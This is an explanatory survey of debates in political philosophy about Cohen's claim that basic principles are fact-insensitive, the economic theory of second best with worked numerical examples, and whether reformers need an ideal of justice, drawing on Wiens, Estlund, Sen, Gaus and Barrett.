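Cohen defines a principle as a general directive that tells agents what they ought or ought not to do. A fact is any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, quotes the three premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does.
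2. The explanation includes or implies a more basic principle, which people could still accept if they came to deny the fact.
3. The chain of explanations cannot go on for ever.
4. Therefore, every principle that rests on a fact also rests, in the end, on a principle that rests on no facts.

In *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, Ronzoni and Valentini work through Cohen's own example of promise-keeping. Someone believes that we should keep our promises because people can pursue their projects safely only when others keep promises. That fact presumably matters because we should help people to pursue their projects, a principle that does not itself depend on the fact about promises. If people could pursue their projects perfectly well even when others broke their promises, we would have less reason to keep promises but just as much reason to help.

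The principle about projects may rest on another fact, for example that people can be happy only if they can pursue their projects. A further principle, perhaps that we should promote people's happiness, must then explain why that fact matters. The principle about happiness may not rest on any fact. If it does, we can ask why that fact matters too, and Cohen expects the answers to run out quickly.

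Estlund (2016), in *G. A. Cohen's critique of the original position*, points out that this reasoning contains two claims. The first is that behind any principle that depends on certain facts is a deeper one that does not depend on those facts. The second is that some principles depend on no facts at all, which follows only if the chain of principles ends. Cohen thinks it must end because few people believe in an infinite number of principles. He also restricts his thesis to people who clearly understand what their principles are and why they hold them, and nobody could understand an endless series of reasons.

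Some critics remain unconvinced by Cohen's thesis, including Lea Ypi, who argues that it leads to an infinite regress. The appeal to clear understanding concerns only what a clear-headed person can believe, so it does not rule out an endless series of true principles that nobody could grasp in full. But a critic who relies on this possibility still has to accept that each fact needs a principle to make it relevant, which is most of what Cohen wanted to show.

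### What the argument leaves open

The conclusion is that if facts support any principles, then some principles rest on no facts. This does not show that any principle is true, or which ones are basic. A utilitarian might end the chain with happiness and a libertarian with property rights, and both could accept every step of the argument. Cohen was a luck egalitarian, meaning he opposed inequalities that come from bad luck, but he needs separate arguments for that view.

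The argument also does not show that basic principles are useful. Cohen did not mind this, because he thought the question for political philosophy is "not what we should do but what we should ...". Mandle doubts that theorists will learn much about justice this way. Cohen himself admits that it is bewildering to ask which principles would suit beings who resembled human adults but lived for only twenty-four hours.

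Cohen's discussion of utilitarianism shows more clearly why the distinction matters. *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen’s Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, by Johannsen, draws from it two objections about slavery. The first is that a society that adopted utilitarianism might some day have to introduce slavery to maximise happiness. A utilitarian could answer this with good evidence that slavery will never maximise happiness. The second objection is to the claim that slavery would be right *if* it maximised happiness, and evidence about real societies does not answer it. So defenders of a basic principle can ignore complaints that it is impractical, but they cannot dismiss a counterexample as unrealistic.

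Mandle also asks how anyone could justify a principle that rests on no facts. If another principle justified it, it would not be basic, so it seems it must either justify itself or have no justification. In a comment on Mandle's post, the philosopher Tom Hurka answers that explaining why something is true is different from finding out that it is true. Gravity explains why a ball falls, but people discover gravity by watching things fall. In the same way, our judgements about particular cases could be evidence for a basic principle without making it true. This seems right, and it means Cohen's thesis does not require any special insight into basic principles.

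### Justice and rules of regulation

Cohen contrasts principles of justice with "rules of regulation", which a government or a society adopts for their effects. People choose rules such as a tax code or a speed limit, and they need facts to choose well. They do not choose what justice is, but they consider it when choosing the rules, along with cost, stability and whether citizens can tell that others are complying.

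Cohen argues that Rawls's original position cannot identify justice because the imagined representatives weigh all of these considerations together. At best they would arrive at sensible rules of regulation, which he thinks Rawls then mistakes for principles of justice.

Estlund simplifies one of Cohen's examples, about compensation for storm damage. If a government pays for all repairs, some homeowners will take fewer precautions, which is unfair to neighbours who spent their own money protecting their houses. The government could make every claimant pay the first $200, which would reduce the unfairness but not end it. Or it could investigate how careful each household had been and pay accordingly, but this would be enormously expensive. Cohen thinks the investigations would be the most just scheme, but that a sensible government might well choose the $200 charge. Rawls's representatives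 would probably choose it too, and Cohen objects that Rawls would then have to count it as fully just. Cohen thinks the government should admit that it has accepted some injustice to save money.

Estlund replies that Rawls is not looking for the best rules for any real society, since the representatives assume that everyone will comply. He also asks how Cohen knows that expense has nothing to do with justice. Cohen answers that distributive justice compares what different people get, and the total cost of a scheme involves no such comparison. Estlund thinks this is like arguing that pumpkin pie falls short of being a pie because pumpkin has no crust. A theory can take total cost into account and still compare what people get.

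The storm example therefore won't persuade a follower of Rawls who doesn't already share Cohen's views about luck. But Cohen's distinction is useful even to people who reject his egalitarianism. Officials often defend a rule as slightly unfair but worth having, and a theory that defined fairness as whatever the best rule provides would rule out that defense.

The distinction also affects Cohen's view of inability. Starting from the old definition of justice as each person getting her due, he argues that what she is due is no less when nobody can provide it. Estlund suggests that justice might then be an "ought if we can". For example, no government could make people's fortunes exactly equal, but perhaps it ought to if it were able. This view is consistent with "ought implies can" and separate from Estlund's own thesis about likelihood.

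Johannsen develops a similar idea using Gilabert's formula that agents ought to do something *to the extent that they reasonably can*. Principles in this form can conflict in practice without contradicting each other. A society could have reason both to make incomes equal and to make everyone better off, each as far as it reasonably can, even if it has to give up some of one for the other.

### Are the principles made for creatures like us?

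*Facts principles and global justice* (Go, 2023) describes David Miller as an advocate of "political philosophy for earthlings". Miller wants theorists to use evidence from social science and to let facts help ground their principles. According to Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, Miller thinks that even basic political principles are valid only given certain general facts, such as people's limited generosity and the scarcity of what they need, because otherwise political philosophy could not guide people in real politics. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that this reasoning fails.

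Cohen's book answers this kind of objection by separating the question of when people need justice, or can achieve it, from the question of what justice is. Scarcity may explain why people argue over shares of food, but it does not follow that scarcity makes equal shares fair. Cohen agrees that people need facts to decide what to do, which is why he thinks rules of regulation depend on facts. Miller needs the further claim that a principle of justice must guide action, which Cohen rejects.

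Mandle defends a related view in *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)* (2009). In a story of Cohen's, people share manna from heaven equally because they think this is fair. When an extra piece that can't be moved lands on Jane's plot, she destroys it because she doesn't think she should have more than the others for no good reason. Cohen calls her remarkably just. Mandle changes the story so that the people are too isolated ever to share or communicate, and he thinks this Jane is simply foolish. As Mandle reads Rawls, justice sets fair terms for people who live together, need one another and disagree about how to live, so it gives Jane no reason to do anything if she can't interact with anyone.

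A luck egalitarian can accept that Jane would be foolish to destroy the manna and still think the distribution unfair. So the example doesn't refute Cohen, but it shows that he and Rawls may have different subjects in mind when they discuss justice.

Other critics accept Cohen's conclusion but deny that it threatens Rawls. Pogge distinguishes principles that refer to facts from principles that apply only if certain facts hold. "Relieve pain wherever it occurs" refers to pain, but it could be true in a world where nobody suffers. Pogge thinks Cohen would probably accept basic principles that refer to facts in this way. In *How Insensitive*, Kofman (2012) makes the related objection that Rawls could restate his view as a conditional, such as "If people and their circumstances are like this, then a just society follows these principles." The conditional as a whole need not rest on any facts.

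Estlund formulates a principle on Rawls's behalf that rests on no facts, which is that institutions should follow whatever principles the representatives would choose in light of the facts, whatever the facts are. Estlund compares this to the view that murder is wrong because God forbids it. Anyone who holds this view also needs the deeper principle that people should obey God, whatever God commands, but God's commands still determine what is right and wrong. Similarly, Rawls could accept the principle Estlund formulates and keep all his conclusions about institutions, as Cohen acknowledges.

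Cohen replies that a procedure cannot be the ultimate basis for moral principles, because something has to justify using it. Rawls designed the original position to treat people as free and equal, and Cohen takes the requirement to treat them this way to be a moral principle that Rawls did not derive from the procedure.

Ronzoni and Valentini defend constructivism, the view that principles are valid because a suitable procedure would produce them. They suggest that its ultimate basis could be a principle about how to reason, which is that theorists should not start from assumptions they cannot plausibly claim to know are true. They add that nobody has a compelling proof for or against moral truths that exist independently of us. Suppose one person wants a social hierarchy, another wants extra goods for people with ginger hair, and a third wants equality. None of them can prove the others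 wrong, and they have no reason to let one person decide, since that person would know no more about the right answer than the rest. Ronzoni and Valentini conclude that it would be irrational to impose any of these views, so the group needs rules that everyone can regard as justified. They think this explains why the procedure treats people as free and equal, without assuming that freedom and equality are moral ideals.

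If Ronzoni and Valentini are right, Cohen's argument cannot refute constructivism by itself. Cohen says his argument is neutral about whether independent moral truths exist, but constructivists adopt their method because they are agnostic about that question. To show that they are wrong to do so, he would have to take a side in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Alternatively, he could show that principles about reasoning never produce duties without a moral principle. Ronzoni and Valentini admit that they have only sketched how principles about reasoning could produce duties on their own.

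The sketch has a gap, because a person who knows that he cannot prove his view may still not care whether other people find his rules justified. He may be arrogant or unjust, but it is hard to see what mistake in *reasoning* he has made. Estlund expects Cohen to ask what gives the constructivist's method its moral significance, if not a deeper principle. The question is a good one, but that principle might only be that we owe one another justifications, which is very different from Cohen's egalitarianism.

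### Wiens on ranking and directing

Cohen's definition of a basic principle assumes that it tells agents what to do. Wiens (2016) questions this assumption in *Will The Real Principles of Justice Please Stand Up?* Much as Valentini does, he separates *evaluative* principles, which rank possibilities, from *directive* ones, which require, permit or forbid actions. In his model from *Against Ideal Guidance* (2014), theorists arrive at directive principles by ranking the possibilities, removing the infeasible ones and describing the best of the rest.

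Suppose people value equal incomes, high total welfare and freedom from state interference in their choice of work. If everyone worked equally hard however their income compared with others', a government could equalise incomes after tax without reducing welfare or freedom, so it should do so. If people work harder only when they can get ahead of others, equal incomes will mean either less production or more coercion, so the best balance will probably include some inequality. The values are the same in both cases, but the facts about motivation change what the government should do.

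Wiens then considers whether any directive could be basic. He proposes that one directive is more basic than another if it covers all the possibilities the other covers and more. In the case of Professor Procrastinate, "accept and review" is more basic than "decline" because it covers both the possibilities in which he finishes the review and those in which he doesn't, while "decline" covers only the latter. By this reasoning, the most basic directive of justice would have to cover every possibility.

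Estlund's candidate is the set of principles that would work best if everyone met all their moral requirements. Wiens objects that people could meet those requirements for very different reasons. Angels would behave well without supervision, while scoundrels would need monitoring and penalties, so they would have less privacy and liberty than angels for the same level of security. The two groups need different institutions, and only the principles for angels make no allowance for bad character.

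This leaves Estlund with a dilemma. If the principles for angels apply to everyone, human beings face the same basic demands of justice as a society that needs no penalties. If they apply only to angels, each population has its own principles and none is basic for all. Wiens expects most people to find the standard for angels unappealing, though he grants that some may accept it. Estlund denies that his standard is for angels, but Wiens suspects that by "angels" Estlund means people who do more than morality requires.

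Wiens therefore proposes that basic principles only rank possibilities, including ones nobody can bring about. This preserves much of Cohen's view. Equality could be a basic value even if every workable tax system allowed some inequality, and the best feasible rules could still rank below an unachievable alternative. But Cohen has to give up the claim that his basic principles are directives, and Wiens does not concede that the rankings are independent of facts.

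Rawls and Miller can still hold that principles telling people what to do depend on human motives and available resources, but they have to accept that such principles are not the most basic ones. Rawls's principles are then a proposed solution to the problem of finding fair terms of cooperation under certain conditions, and people facing different conditions might need different principles.

This argument assumes Wiens's model, which not everyone will accept. Many people think the duty not to torture limits what anyone may do to bring about a better outcome, and they may doubt that this duty comes from a ranking at all. Wiens can include how an outcome came about in its description, so that a world in which someone tortured a prisoner to prevent a crime ranks lower because of the torture. A critic could still answer that this world ranks lower because torture is wrong, in which case the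 directive comes before the ranking.

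## When an ideal is out of reach, is the closest approximation best?

If people agree on which society would be best but cannot bring it about, aiming for the available society that most resembles it can be a mistake. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this in their 1956 paper "The General Theory of Second Best". Other economists had proved that perfectly competitive markets are efficient under strict conditions. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that this result does not imply that governments should make real markets as close to perfect competition as they can.

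In Lipsey and Lancaster's theory, the "second best" is the best option that remains when one condition of the ideal is not met. That option might rank 47th among all imaginable options, as Wiens (2015) points out in *Assessing Ideal Theories*. In everyday politics, the phrase usually means a compromise. Bertram (2023), in *The politics of the second-best*, uses it this way for policies that fall short of the nearly open borders he would prefer.

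### The theorem

Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates the mathematics from its economic interpretation. The model has three parts:

- a list of quantities, x₁, …, xₙ, that can vary continuously
- an objective function, F(x₁, …, xₙ), which gives the value of each combination of quantities
- a constraint, G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0, which says which combinations are available.

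In economics, the quantities are amounts of goods, F is social welfare and G describes what the economy can produce. Let Fᵢ be the extra value of having slightly more of good i, and Gᵢ the extra cost of producing it. The best available combination then satisfies these "optimum conditions":

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ, for every i from 1 to n − 1.

The left side is how much of good n consumers would give up for one more unit of good i, and the right side is how much of good n must be given up to produce that unit. If consumers value a pound of apples as much as three pounds of bananas, but growing it means giving up only two, farmers should grow more apples and fewer bananas. At the optimum, no such switch would make consumers better off.

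Now suppose something blocks one of these conditions, so that

F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ, where k is not 1.

In one of Wiens's examples, the obstacle is a coconut monopoly. A coconut costs $1.50 to produce and a pound of apples costs $3, but both sell for $3. Consumers therefore buy as though one coconut were worth one pound of apples, even though the economy could produce two coconuts for the cost of that pound. If the government can't remove the monopoly, should it make sure that apples and bananas sell at cost?

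To answer this, Lipsey and Lancaster add the blocked condition to the problem as a second constraint and maximise F again. A standard method for maximising under constraints, which uses "Lagrange multipliers", gives an equation for each good:

Fᵢ − βGᵢ − μHᵢ = 0.

Here β and μ reflect how much value the two constraints cost, and Hᵢ is the effect of slightly more of good i on the blocked condition. Dividing one equation by another gives the new optimum conditions:

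Fᵢ/Fₙ = (βGᵢ + μHᵢ) / (βGₙ + μHₙ).

These conditions match the original ones only if the terms containing μ vanish or cancel out. But μ is not zero, because the new constraint rules out the ideal. So the remaining conditions of the ideal are in general no longer desirable, even if people could still meet them.

In the fruit market, for example, if many people buy apples only because the monopoly makes coconuts expensive, a tax on apples would lead some of them to buy coconuts instead. The tax would be a flaw in a perfect market, but here it partly corrects for the monopoly.

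The original condition between two other goods still holds if having more of either has no effect on the blocked condition, because H is then zero for both. Economists call functions "separable" when goods do not interact in this way. Wiens reports that they regard this as a special case, since a real economy has thousands of products and many different consumers. But some philosophers overstate the theorem. Hammerton and Patra point out in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?* that it shows only that nobody can assume the second best will be similar to the ideal. It does not imply that the second best *must* differ from the ideal in every respect, and it gives no estimate of how often approximation fails.

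### A polluting monopoly

A numerical example shows how a partial improvement can do harm. Suppose buyers would pay 10 − Q for the last of Q units of a product. Each unit costs 2 to make, and the pollution from making it does 4 worth of harm to other people. The full cost to society is therefore 6 a unit, so the best output is 4 units, where buyers value the last unit at exactly 6.

If a monopolist makes the product, its revenue is (10 − Q) × Q, and one more unit adds 10 − 2Q. The monopolist raises output until this equals its own cost of 2 per unit, which also happens at 4 units. It ignores the pollution, but it restricts output to keep the price up, and the two faults exactly offset each other.

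A government could break up the monopoly, so that competition pushes the price down to cost. It could also tax the product at 4 a unit to cover the harm from pollution.

| Policy | Output | Value to buyers | Production cost | Pollution harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reform | 4 | 32 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Break up the monopoly only | 8 | 48 | 16 | 32 | 0 |
| Tax pollution only | 2 | 18 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
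| Both reforms | 4 | 32 | 8 | 16 | 8 |

A perfect market has no monopolies and no unpriced pollution, so each reform makes this market more like a perfect one. But either reform alone leaves society worse off. For example, breaking up only the monopoly doubles output and eliminates the entire net benefit.

This example is closely related to Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem but is not strictly an instance of it. Wiens distinguishes the background conditions economists assume in a model, such as the absence of monopoly and pollution, from the optimum conditions they derive from it. The theorem is about derived conditions. Here the derived condition is that the price should equal the full social cost of 6. The polluting monopoly meets this condition even though both assumptions fail. Breaking up the monopoly lowers the price to 2, which violates the condition.

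Wiens thinks political philosophers have often missed this distinction. Rawls's theory assumes a society that has no dealings with other countries. Real countries do have such dealings, so some critics infer from the theorem that his principles may not apply to them. The theorem doesn't show this, because it applies when one of the *principles* goes unmet. For example, a government that will never secure equal basic liberties can't assume that it should still satisfy Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off.

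The theorem therefore doesn't refute people who treat an ideal as a long-range target and expect to reach it. To use it against them, a critic would have to show that at least one principle will remain unmet, and Wiens knows of no evidence that this is true of ideals in general. But the theorem does count against a claim ideal theorists often add, that we should get as close to the ideal as we can even if we never reach it.

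### Cars, wine and compensation

Goodin brought the problem into political theory in *Political Ideals and Political Practice* (1995). He warns that what we want in a first-best world may be an imperfect guide to choosing among second-best ones. His example is a buyer whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. If the dealer has none, the buyer may well prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, though the Ford shares two of the ideal car's three features and the Mercedes shares none. Sen makes a similar point with wine. Someone who prefers red to white may prefer either to a mixture, even though the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is.

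Hammerton and Patra note that the theorem can't establish the point about the car, because it requires quantities that vary smoothly, and a car's colour isn't one. They prefer the term "fallacy of approximation", from Estlund's later book. Estlund says people commit this fallacy when they see that a set of conditions is valuable as a whole and infer that meeting more of them is always better than meeting fewer.

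A patient with a sprained ankle and dry eyes needs an ointment and eye drops, and if the pharmacy has only one of them, he should take it. But suppose another patient needs one pill for a heart condition and a second to control the first pill's dangerous side effects. If the second pill is out of stock, taking only the first may be worse than taking neither. Coming close to an ideal can also fail to help when there is a threshold. In another of Hammerton and Patra's cases, a government adds $1,000 to the pension of anyone who contributes at least that much, so a saver who contributes $900 comes close to the ideal amount but doesn't get the government's $1,000.

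Estlund gives an example similar to the heart pills. An impartial society might do better without schemes for compensating victims of injustice, but a selfish society needs them. Abolishing them in the selfish society would add one feature of the ideal but leave victims without a remedy. Estlund thinks social ideals are often "holistic" in this way, so piecemeal "improvements" can do damage.

### Features and values

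A natural reply is that these examples measure closeness in the wrong way. People don't like red wine for its colour, so a drink that is nearly red isn't close to what they want. Similarly, the reason the ideal society has no compensation schemes is not that it is better to have fewer government offices. If closeness depends on how many injustices go without a remedy, the selfish society is closer to the ideal with the schemes than without them.

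Goodin concedes that the problem arises mainly when people describe an ideal by "surface attributes", such as a market economy or open borders, rather than by the values behind them. *The Problem of the Second Best* (Räikkä 2000) also examines how the theorem depends on how we describe the options. If the reply is right, reformers should be careful about copying ideal institutions, but they can still try to get as close as possible to ideal levels of freedom, equality and other values.

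The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this reply precise. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, considers goods that are valuable in themselves and assumes that they are separable, so that the total value of a society is a sum:

V(x₁, …, xₙ) = V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ).

He also assumes that more of each good is always better. Without this assumption, the option closest to the ideal could still be worse than one further away. For example, the ideal amount of something might be 7, but if only amounts below 6 are achievable, the best might be 2. With both assumptions, he finds it plausible that the best achievable state is also the closest to the ideal.

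Schwarz's claim is clearly right if one option has at least as much of every good as the others. When the goods compete, it depends on how we measure closeness. Suppose a unit of liberty is worth three times as much as a unit of equality, and the ideal society has 10 units of each. One available society has 9 units of liberty and 5 of equality, and another has 7 of liberty and 9 of equality. The first is 6 units short of the ideal in total and the second only 4, but the first is better, with a value of 32 against 30. To make closeness agree with value, we have to count each missing unit of liberty three times. Schwarz's claim is then defensible, but it doesn't help a reformer choose, because anyone who knows to weight liberty that way can already rank the two societies directly.

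The assumption that the goods are separable is also disputable. Freedom may be worth little to people who are afraid to leave their homes, and some people think happiness is worth less when it is undeserved. If basic values interact like this, their total value is not a simple sum. Some recent models of the long-term future instead multiply factors together, so a very low score on one greatly reduces the total.

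### When principles are second best

Many philosophers conclude from the reply about surface features that the theorem matters only for institutions and policies, not for principles. Wiens disagrees, because some principles state how a society should balance several values when it can't fully achieve all of them. For example, one such principle says that a society should meet people's basic needs before it equalises their political rights. These principles come from a problem of the same form as Lipsey and Lancaster's, with values such as freedom, equality and security in place of apples and coconuts. If a society can't achieve one ideal balance, it shouldn't necessarily keep to the others.

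Wiens illustrates this with an equation in which the value of a society is its freedom times its equality times its security. His example doesn't quite work, because its two ideal balances are the same equation, so blocking one also blocks the other. We can fix this by keeping his formula for value and using a simpler constraint.

Suppose a society has 18 units of effort to divide among freedom, equality and security. The best division is 6 units each, for a value of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, and the ideal balance between any two of the values is one to one. Now suppose that, for constitutional reasons, freedom always receives twice as much effort as security. The society could still keep freedom and equality in their ideal balance:

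| Division | Freedom | Equality | Security | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 6 | 6 | 6 | 216 |
| Keeps freedom equal to equality | 7.2 | 7.2 | 3.6 | about 187 |
| Best under the new constraint | 8 | 6 | 4 | 192 |

The society loses about 5 points of value by keeping the remaining ideal balance, even though more of each good is always better and nothing in the example is a surface feature. Schwarz points out, however, that the theorem is about ratios and does not imply that every quantity must change. In this example, equality is still 6 units.

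Wiens also argues that only some obstacles have this effect. Suppose the constitution places no limit on the balance, but equality and security come to take twice as much effort per unit. The best division of the 18 units of effort then produces 6 units of freedom and 3 each of equality and security. As expected, the society ends up with less of what now takes more effort. Or suppose that equality can't rise above 3 units. The society should then divide the remaining 15 equally between freedom and security, which is the ideal balance between them, because a cap on equality alone doesn't alter the conditions that relate the other two. Wiens concludes that the theorem's warning about *unexpected* departures from the ideal applies when something blocks an ideal balance, and not whenever conditions are bad.

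This corrects a common overstatement, but a reformer can go wrong in the other cases too. Under the cap on equality, freedom and security should each rise to 7.5 units, for a value of about 169. A reformer who copied the ideal *amounts* of freedom and security would stop at 6 units of each, leave 3 units of effort unused and reach a value of 108. Wiens can fairly call the right adjustment predictable, but to predict it the reformer has to know why the ideal amounts were 6.

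Wiens's argument applies only to principles that people derive by weighing more basic values. It doesn't show that freedom or equality stops being valuable when part of the ideal is out of reach. Wiens leaves open whether reasoning about the most basic principles can be modeled in the same way, and so whether they face a second-best problem of their own.

### What a reformer has to know

Before copying part of an ideal, a reformer needs to know what that part does when the rest is missing. Some parts help on their own. Eye drops work without an ankle ointment, and a rule against torture presumably does good whether or not a country has fair elections. Other parts are useful only in combination. To tell which kind a part is, the reformer has to understand why it belongs to the ideal.

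The size of the effects also matters. Breaking up the polluting monopoly lowers the net benefit when each unit does 4 worth of damage. If the damage were 1 a unit, the breakup would raise the net benefit from 20 to 24. The two options break even at 2 a unit, so an official deciding whether to act has to estimate the harm from pollution, and knowing that perfect markets contain no monopolies doesn't help with that estimate.

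The value of a partial reform also depends on whether the missing part will follow. If the legislature is certain to tax pollution, breaking up the monopoly raises the net benefit from 6 to 8 once the tax is in force. Without the tax, breaking up the monopoly lowers it from 8 to 0. The order of reforms can therefore matter, especially in a long series.

Wiens concludes that someone who wants to use an ideal as a target has two options. She can give evidence that people are likely enough to reach it, which means studying what causes present conditions and what could change them. Or she can estimate what would result from trying to get close to the ideal, and show that this is better than the other feasible results. Once she has shown this, her proposal's resemblance to the ideal gives her no further reason to support it.

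Officials rarely have all of this information. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when a government can reach neither the ideal nor the true second best, it should under quite general conditions follow the rules for the ideal wherever it can. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, disputes this, arguing that the effect of a policy change depends on its context. The monopoly example supports Lipsey, since whether the breakup helps or harms depends on how much harm the pollution does per unit. But the official may not need an exact figure. A rough estimate is enough if the harm from pollution is clearly well above or well below 2 a unit.

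## Do we need an ideal in order to compare or improve societies?

If resemblance to the ideal is a poor guide to reform, reformers may not need an ideal at all. Sen argues in "What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?" (2006), and at greater length in a 2009 book, that knowing what a perfectly just society would be like is neither sufficient nor necessary for ranking two imperfect ones. He calls theories that start from the perfect society "transcendental", and his leading example is Rawls's.

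### Ranking two imperfect societies

Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, a lecture with the same title as his later book, compares two versions of the United States. One is the country as it then was, with more than 40 million people lacking medical insurance. The other insures them all but keeps its other problems. Neither is perfectly just, so someone who has only a description of perfect justice can classify both as "not just" but cannot rank them. Ranking them by how closely they resemble the ideal is risky because of the problem of the second best.

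A follower of Rawls could fairly object that his theory does more than sort societies into just and unjust. Rawls puts his principles in order of priority, so people can ask how badly each country violates them. But they can then rank the countries by those principles without imagining a society that satisfies them completely.

To show that an ideal isn't necessary either, Sen remarks that knowing Everest is the world's highest mountain doesn't help us compare Kilimanjaro with McKinley. La Vie des idées (2010) suggests a possible reply. Mountains are easy to compare because everyone knows how to measure height, but people have no agreed measure of justice, so perhaps they need an ideal to know what they are measuring. Another of Sen's examples avoids this difficulty. There is no agreed measure of artistic merit, but people can argue for a Picasso over a Dalí without first identifying the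 perfect painting.

Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) agrees with part of Sen's claim that an ideal is redundant. Some comparisons, though, do need one. Jacob Barrett's *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory* (2026) considers whether an ideal provides a benchmark for judging which of two societies is more just. Barrett gives the example of a judge at a Charlie Chaplin look-alike contest who could not rank the contestants without ever having seen Chaplin.

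Barrett doubts that we need an ideal to compare how just societies are. To rank societies by how far they depart from an ideal society with no oppression, we must be able to tell how much oppression each one contains, and if we can do that, we can compare them directly. We would need the ideal only if justice had a "sweet spot", so that a society could be unjust by having either too much or too little of something, and Barrett has never come across a plausible principle like that. Punishment may be an exception, since a sentence can be too harsh or too lenient, but a judge can often tell which of two sentences is worse without describing a perfect legal system.

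Sen also denies that people need to rank every pair of options. Suppose a health ministry could open clinics in the poorest region, shorten waiting lists everywhere or build itself new offices. Its officials agree that the offices are the worst choice, but can't agree on how to rank the other two. In the terms of *The Idea of Justice*, those two are both "maximal", because no option ranks above either, but neither is "best", because neither ranks at least as high as every alternative. This incomplete ranking is still enough to rule out the offices.

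Some gaps in a ranking are tentative, and officials could fill them with better information about, say, how many patients each plan would help. Others are "assertive", meaning that, according to the theory itself, two options cannot be ranked. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) mentions a conflict that Marx saw between letting workers keep the product of their labour and distributing goods according to need. Such a conflict may leave a government without an answer to the question it faces. An ideal wouldn't help much, because theorists would have to settle the same conflict to describe the ideal.

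### Improvements that block better ones

Kamm observes in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that Sen does without an ideal both when he compares societies and when he recommends action. These positions need separate defences. A climber can compare two small mountains without knowing about Everest, but she has to know where the highest summit is if she wants to stand on it.

The philosopher A. John Simmons made this objection in "Ideal and Nonideal Theory" (2010), arguing that a reform that makes a society more just now can prevent it from becoming much more just later. Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, quotes Simmons's warning that such reforms may "retard", "stall" or "permanently block" progress towards overall justice. On this view, reformers need an ideal to tell which improvements lead towards it. Barrett reports that theorists have all but abandoned the stronger claim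 that people cannot address urgent injustices without an ideal. The dispute is now mostly about long-term reform.

Barrett describes two ways in which reforms can interfere with each other. The first, *combinatorial complexity*, is that two reforms may each do good alone but do harm together. Generous welfare programmes and open borders might each make a country more just, but if it adopted both, many new claimants might overwhelm the programmes. The second, *transitional complexity*, is that one reform can make another harder to carry out. Even if the country could sustain both policies, opening the borders first might reduce voters' support for welfare. A reform can also create an interest group that blocks further change, or provoke a backlash, as the prohibition of alcohol did in the United States.

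These examples show that reformers should look beyond the immediate effects of a reform, but not that they need to know what a perfect society is like. A government choosing which of two policies to introduce first can compare the two sequences, including where each is likely to lead. Sen could accept this, because it is still a comparison between two imperfect alternatives. Simmons could answer that any society short of the best might block the way to a better one. That is true, but it helps a reformer only if she can find out what the best society would be.

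### A rugged landscape

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the American political philosopher Gerald Gaus imagines a landscape in which similar societies are neighbours and more just societies stand higher. If the landscape had a single smooth peak, like Mount Fuji, reformers could reach the top by always walking uphill and would not need an ideal. If it were completely jagged, a society very similar to the ideal might still be terrible, so getting closer to the ideal would not be a sign of progress. An ideal is therefore a useful guide only if the landscape has many local peaks but is not random.

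Gaus also thinks people can reliably judge only societies fairly similar to their own, and know much less about how very different institutions would work. He concludes that reformers often face what he calls "The Choice", between a fairly sure improvement nearby and an uncertain ideal in another direction.

A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose nine possible societies stand in a row, and moving from one to the next takes a generation:

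| Society | A | B | C | D (now) | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 55 | 62 | 50 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 45 | 70 | 100 |

This example illustrates Simmons's worry. Reformers who always move to a better neighbouring society go from D to C and then to B, where they stop because both neighbours are worse. Reformers who aim for I have to pass through E and F, which are worse than D, and they arrive after five generations. If reformers go to B first and later decide to aim for I, the journey to I then takes seven generations, the first five of which live in societies less just than B.

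Which route is better depends on how far ahead the reformers look. Over the first five generations, the scores add up to 298 on the route to B and 280 on the route to I. Over ten generations, they add up to 608 on the route to B and 780 on the route to I.

The second comparison assumes that the reformers are right about I. If they can see only two steps ahead, everything to the right of D looks worse, and their belief in H and I rests on theory. Suppose that, if they are wrong, nothing beyond G is better than G and the country stays there. The ten-generation total would then be 425. They would need to be about 52% confident in I for its expected total to exceed B's.

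The calculation doesn't depend on I being the best possible society. If an undiscovered society scored 120, the comparison between B and I would be unchanged. So a distant goal can be worth pursuing, but calling it ideal doesn't give the reformers the evidence they need about what it would be like and what sacrifices reaching it would require.

Gaus prefers an "Open Society", in which people with different ideals live under shared rules and learn from one another. Wiens argues that the Open Society resembles the ideals Gaus rejects, and that it too could tyrannise people's efforts to achieve greater justice. He also thinks that Gaus's navigation metaphor obscures how theorists justify an ideal.

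### Institutions that are better at getting better

Barrett agrees with Simmons that solving problems one at a time is not enough, but he argues that complexity is a problem for ideal theory too. If institutions affect one another in so many ways, nobody can identify the ideal arrangement, or tell which reforms lead towards it, with enough confidence to justify pursuing it. Agreeing on principles doesn't solve this. In his 2026 book, Barrett imagines three followers of Rawls. One thinks a free market would best realise Rawls's principles, another a welfare state and the third socialism, so they would disagree about whether nationalising health care was a step forward.

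Some ideal theorists reply that an ideal can be provisional, so that reformers revise it as they learn. Barrett answers that a provisional ideal is a poor target. If a country accepts losses now to move towards one set of institutions, and later decides that another set is ideal, its sacrifices may only have taken it further from the second set.

Barrett suggests that reformers should instead make institutions more "progressive", meaning better at improving themselves. Progressive institutions can try many solutions, keep the ones that work, drop the others and learn from both. For example, a legislature could pass laws that expire unless it renews them, or let regions try different policies. Some regions would probably adopt unjust policies, so a country that experimented like this would not be ideal. But it might become more just in the long run than a country that committed to its best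 guess. Barrett compares this to testing several new drugs during a pandemic. The trials delay the use of the best drug, but they make sense if nobody knows which one it is and the others could be dangerous.

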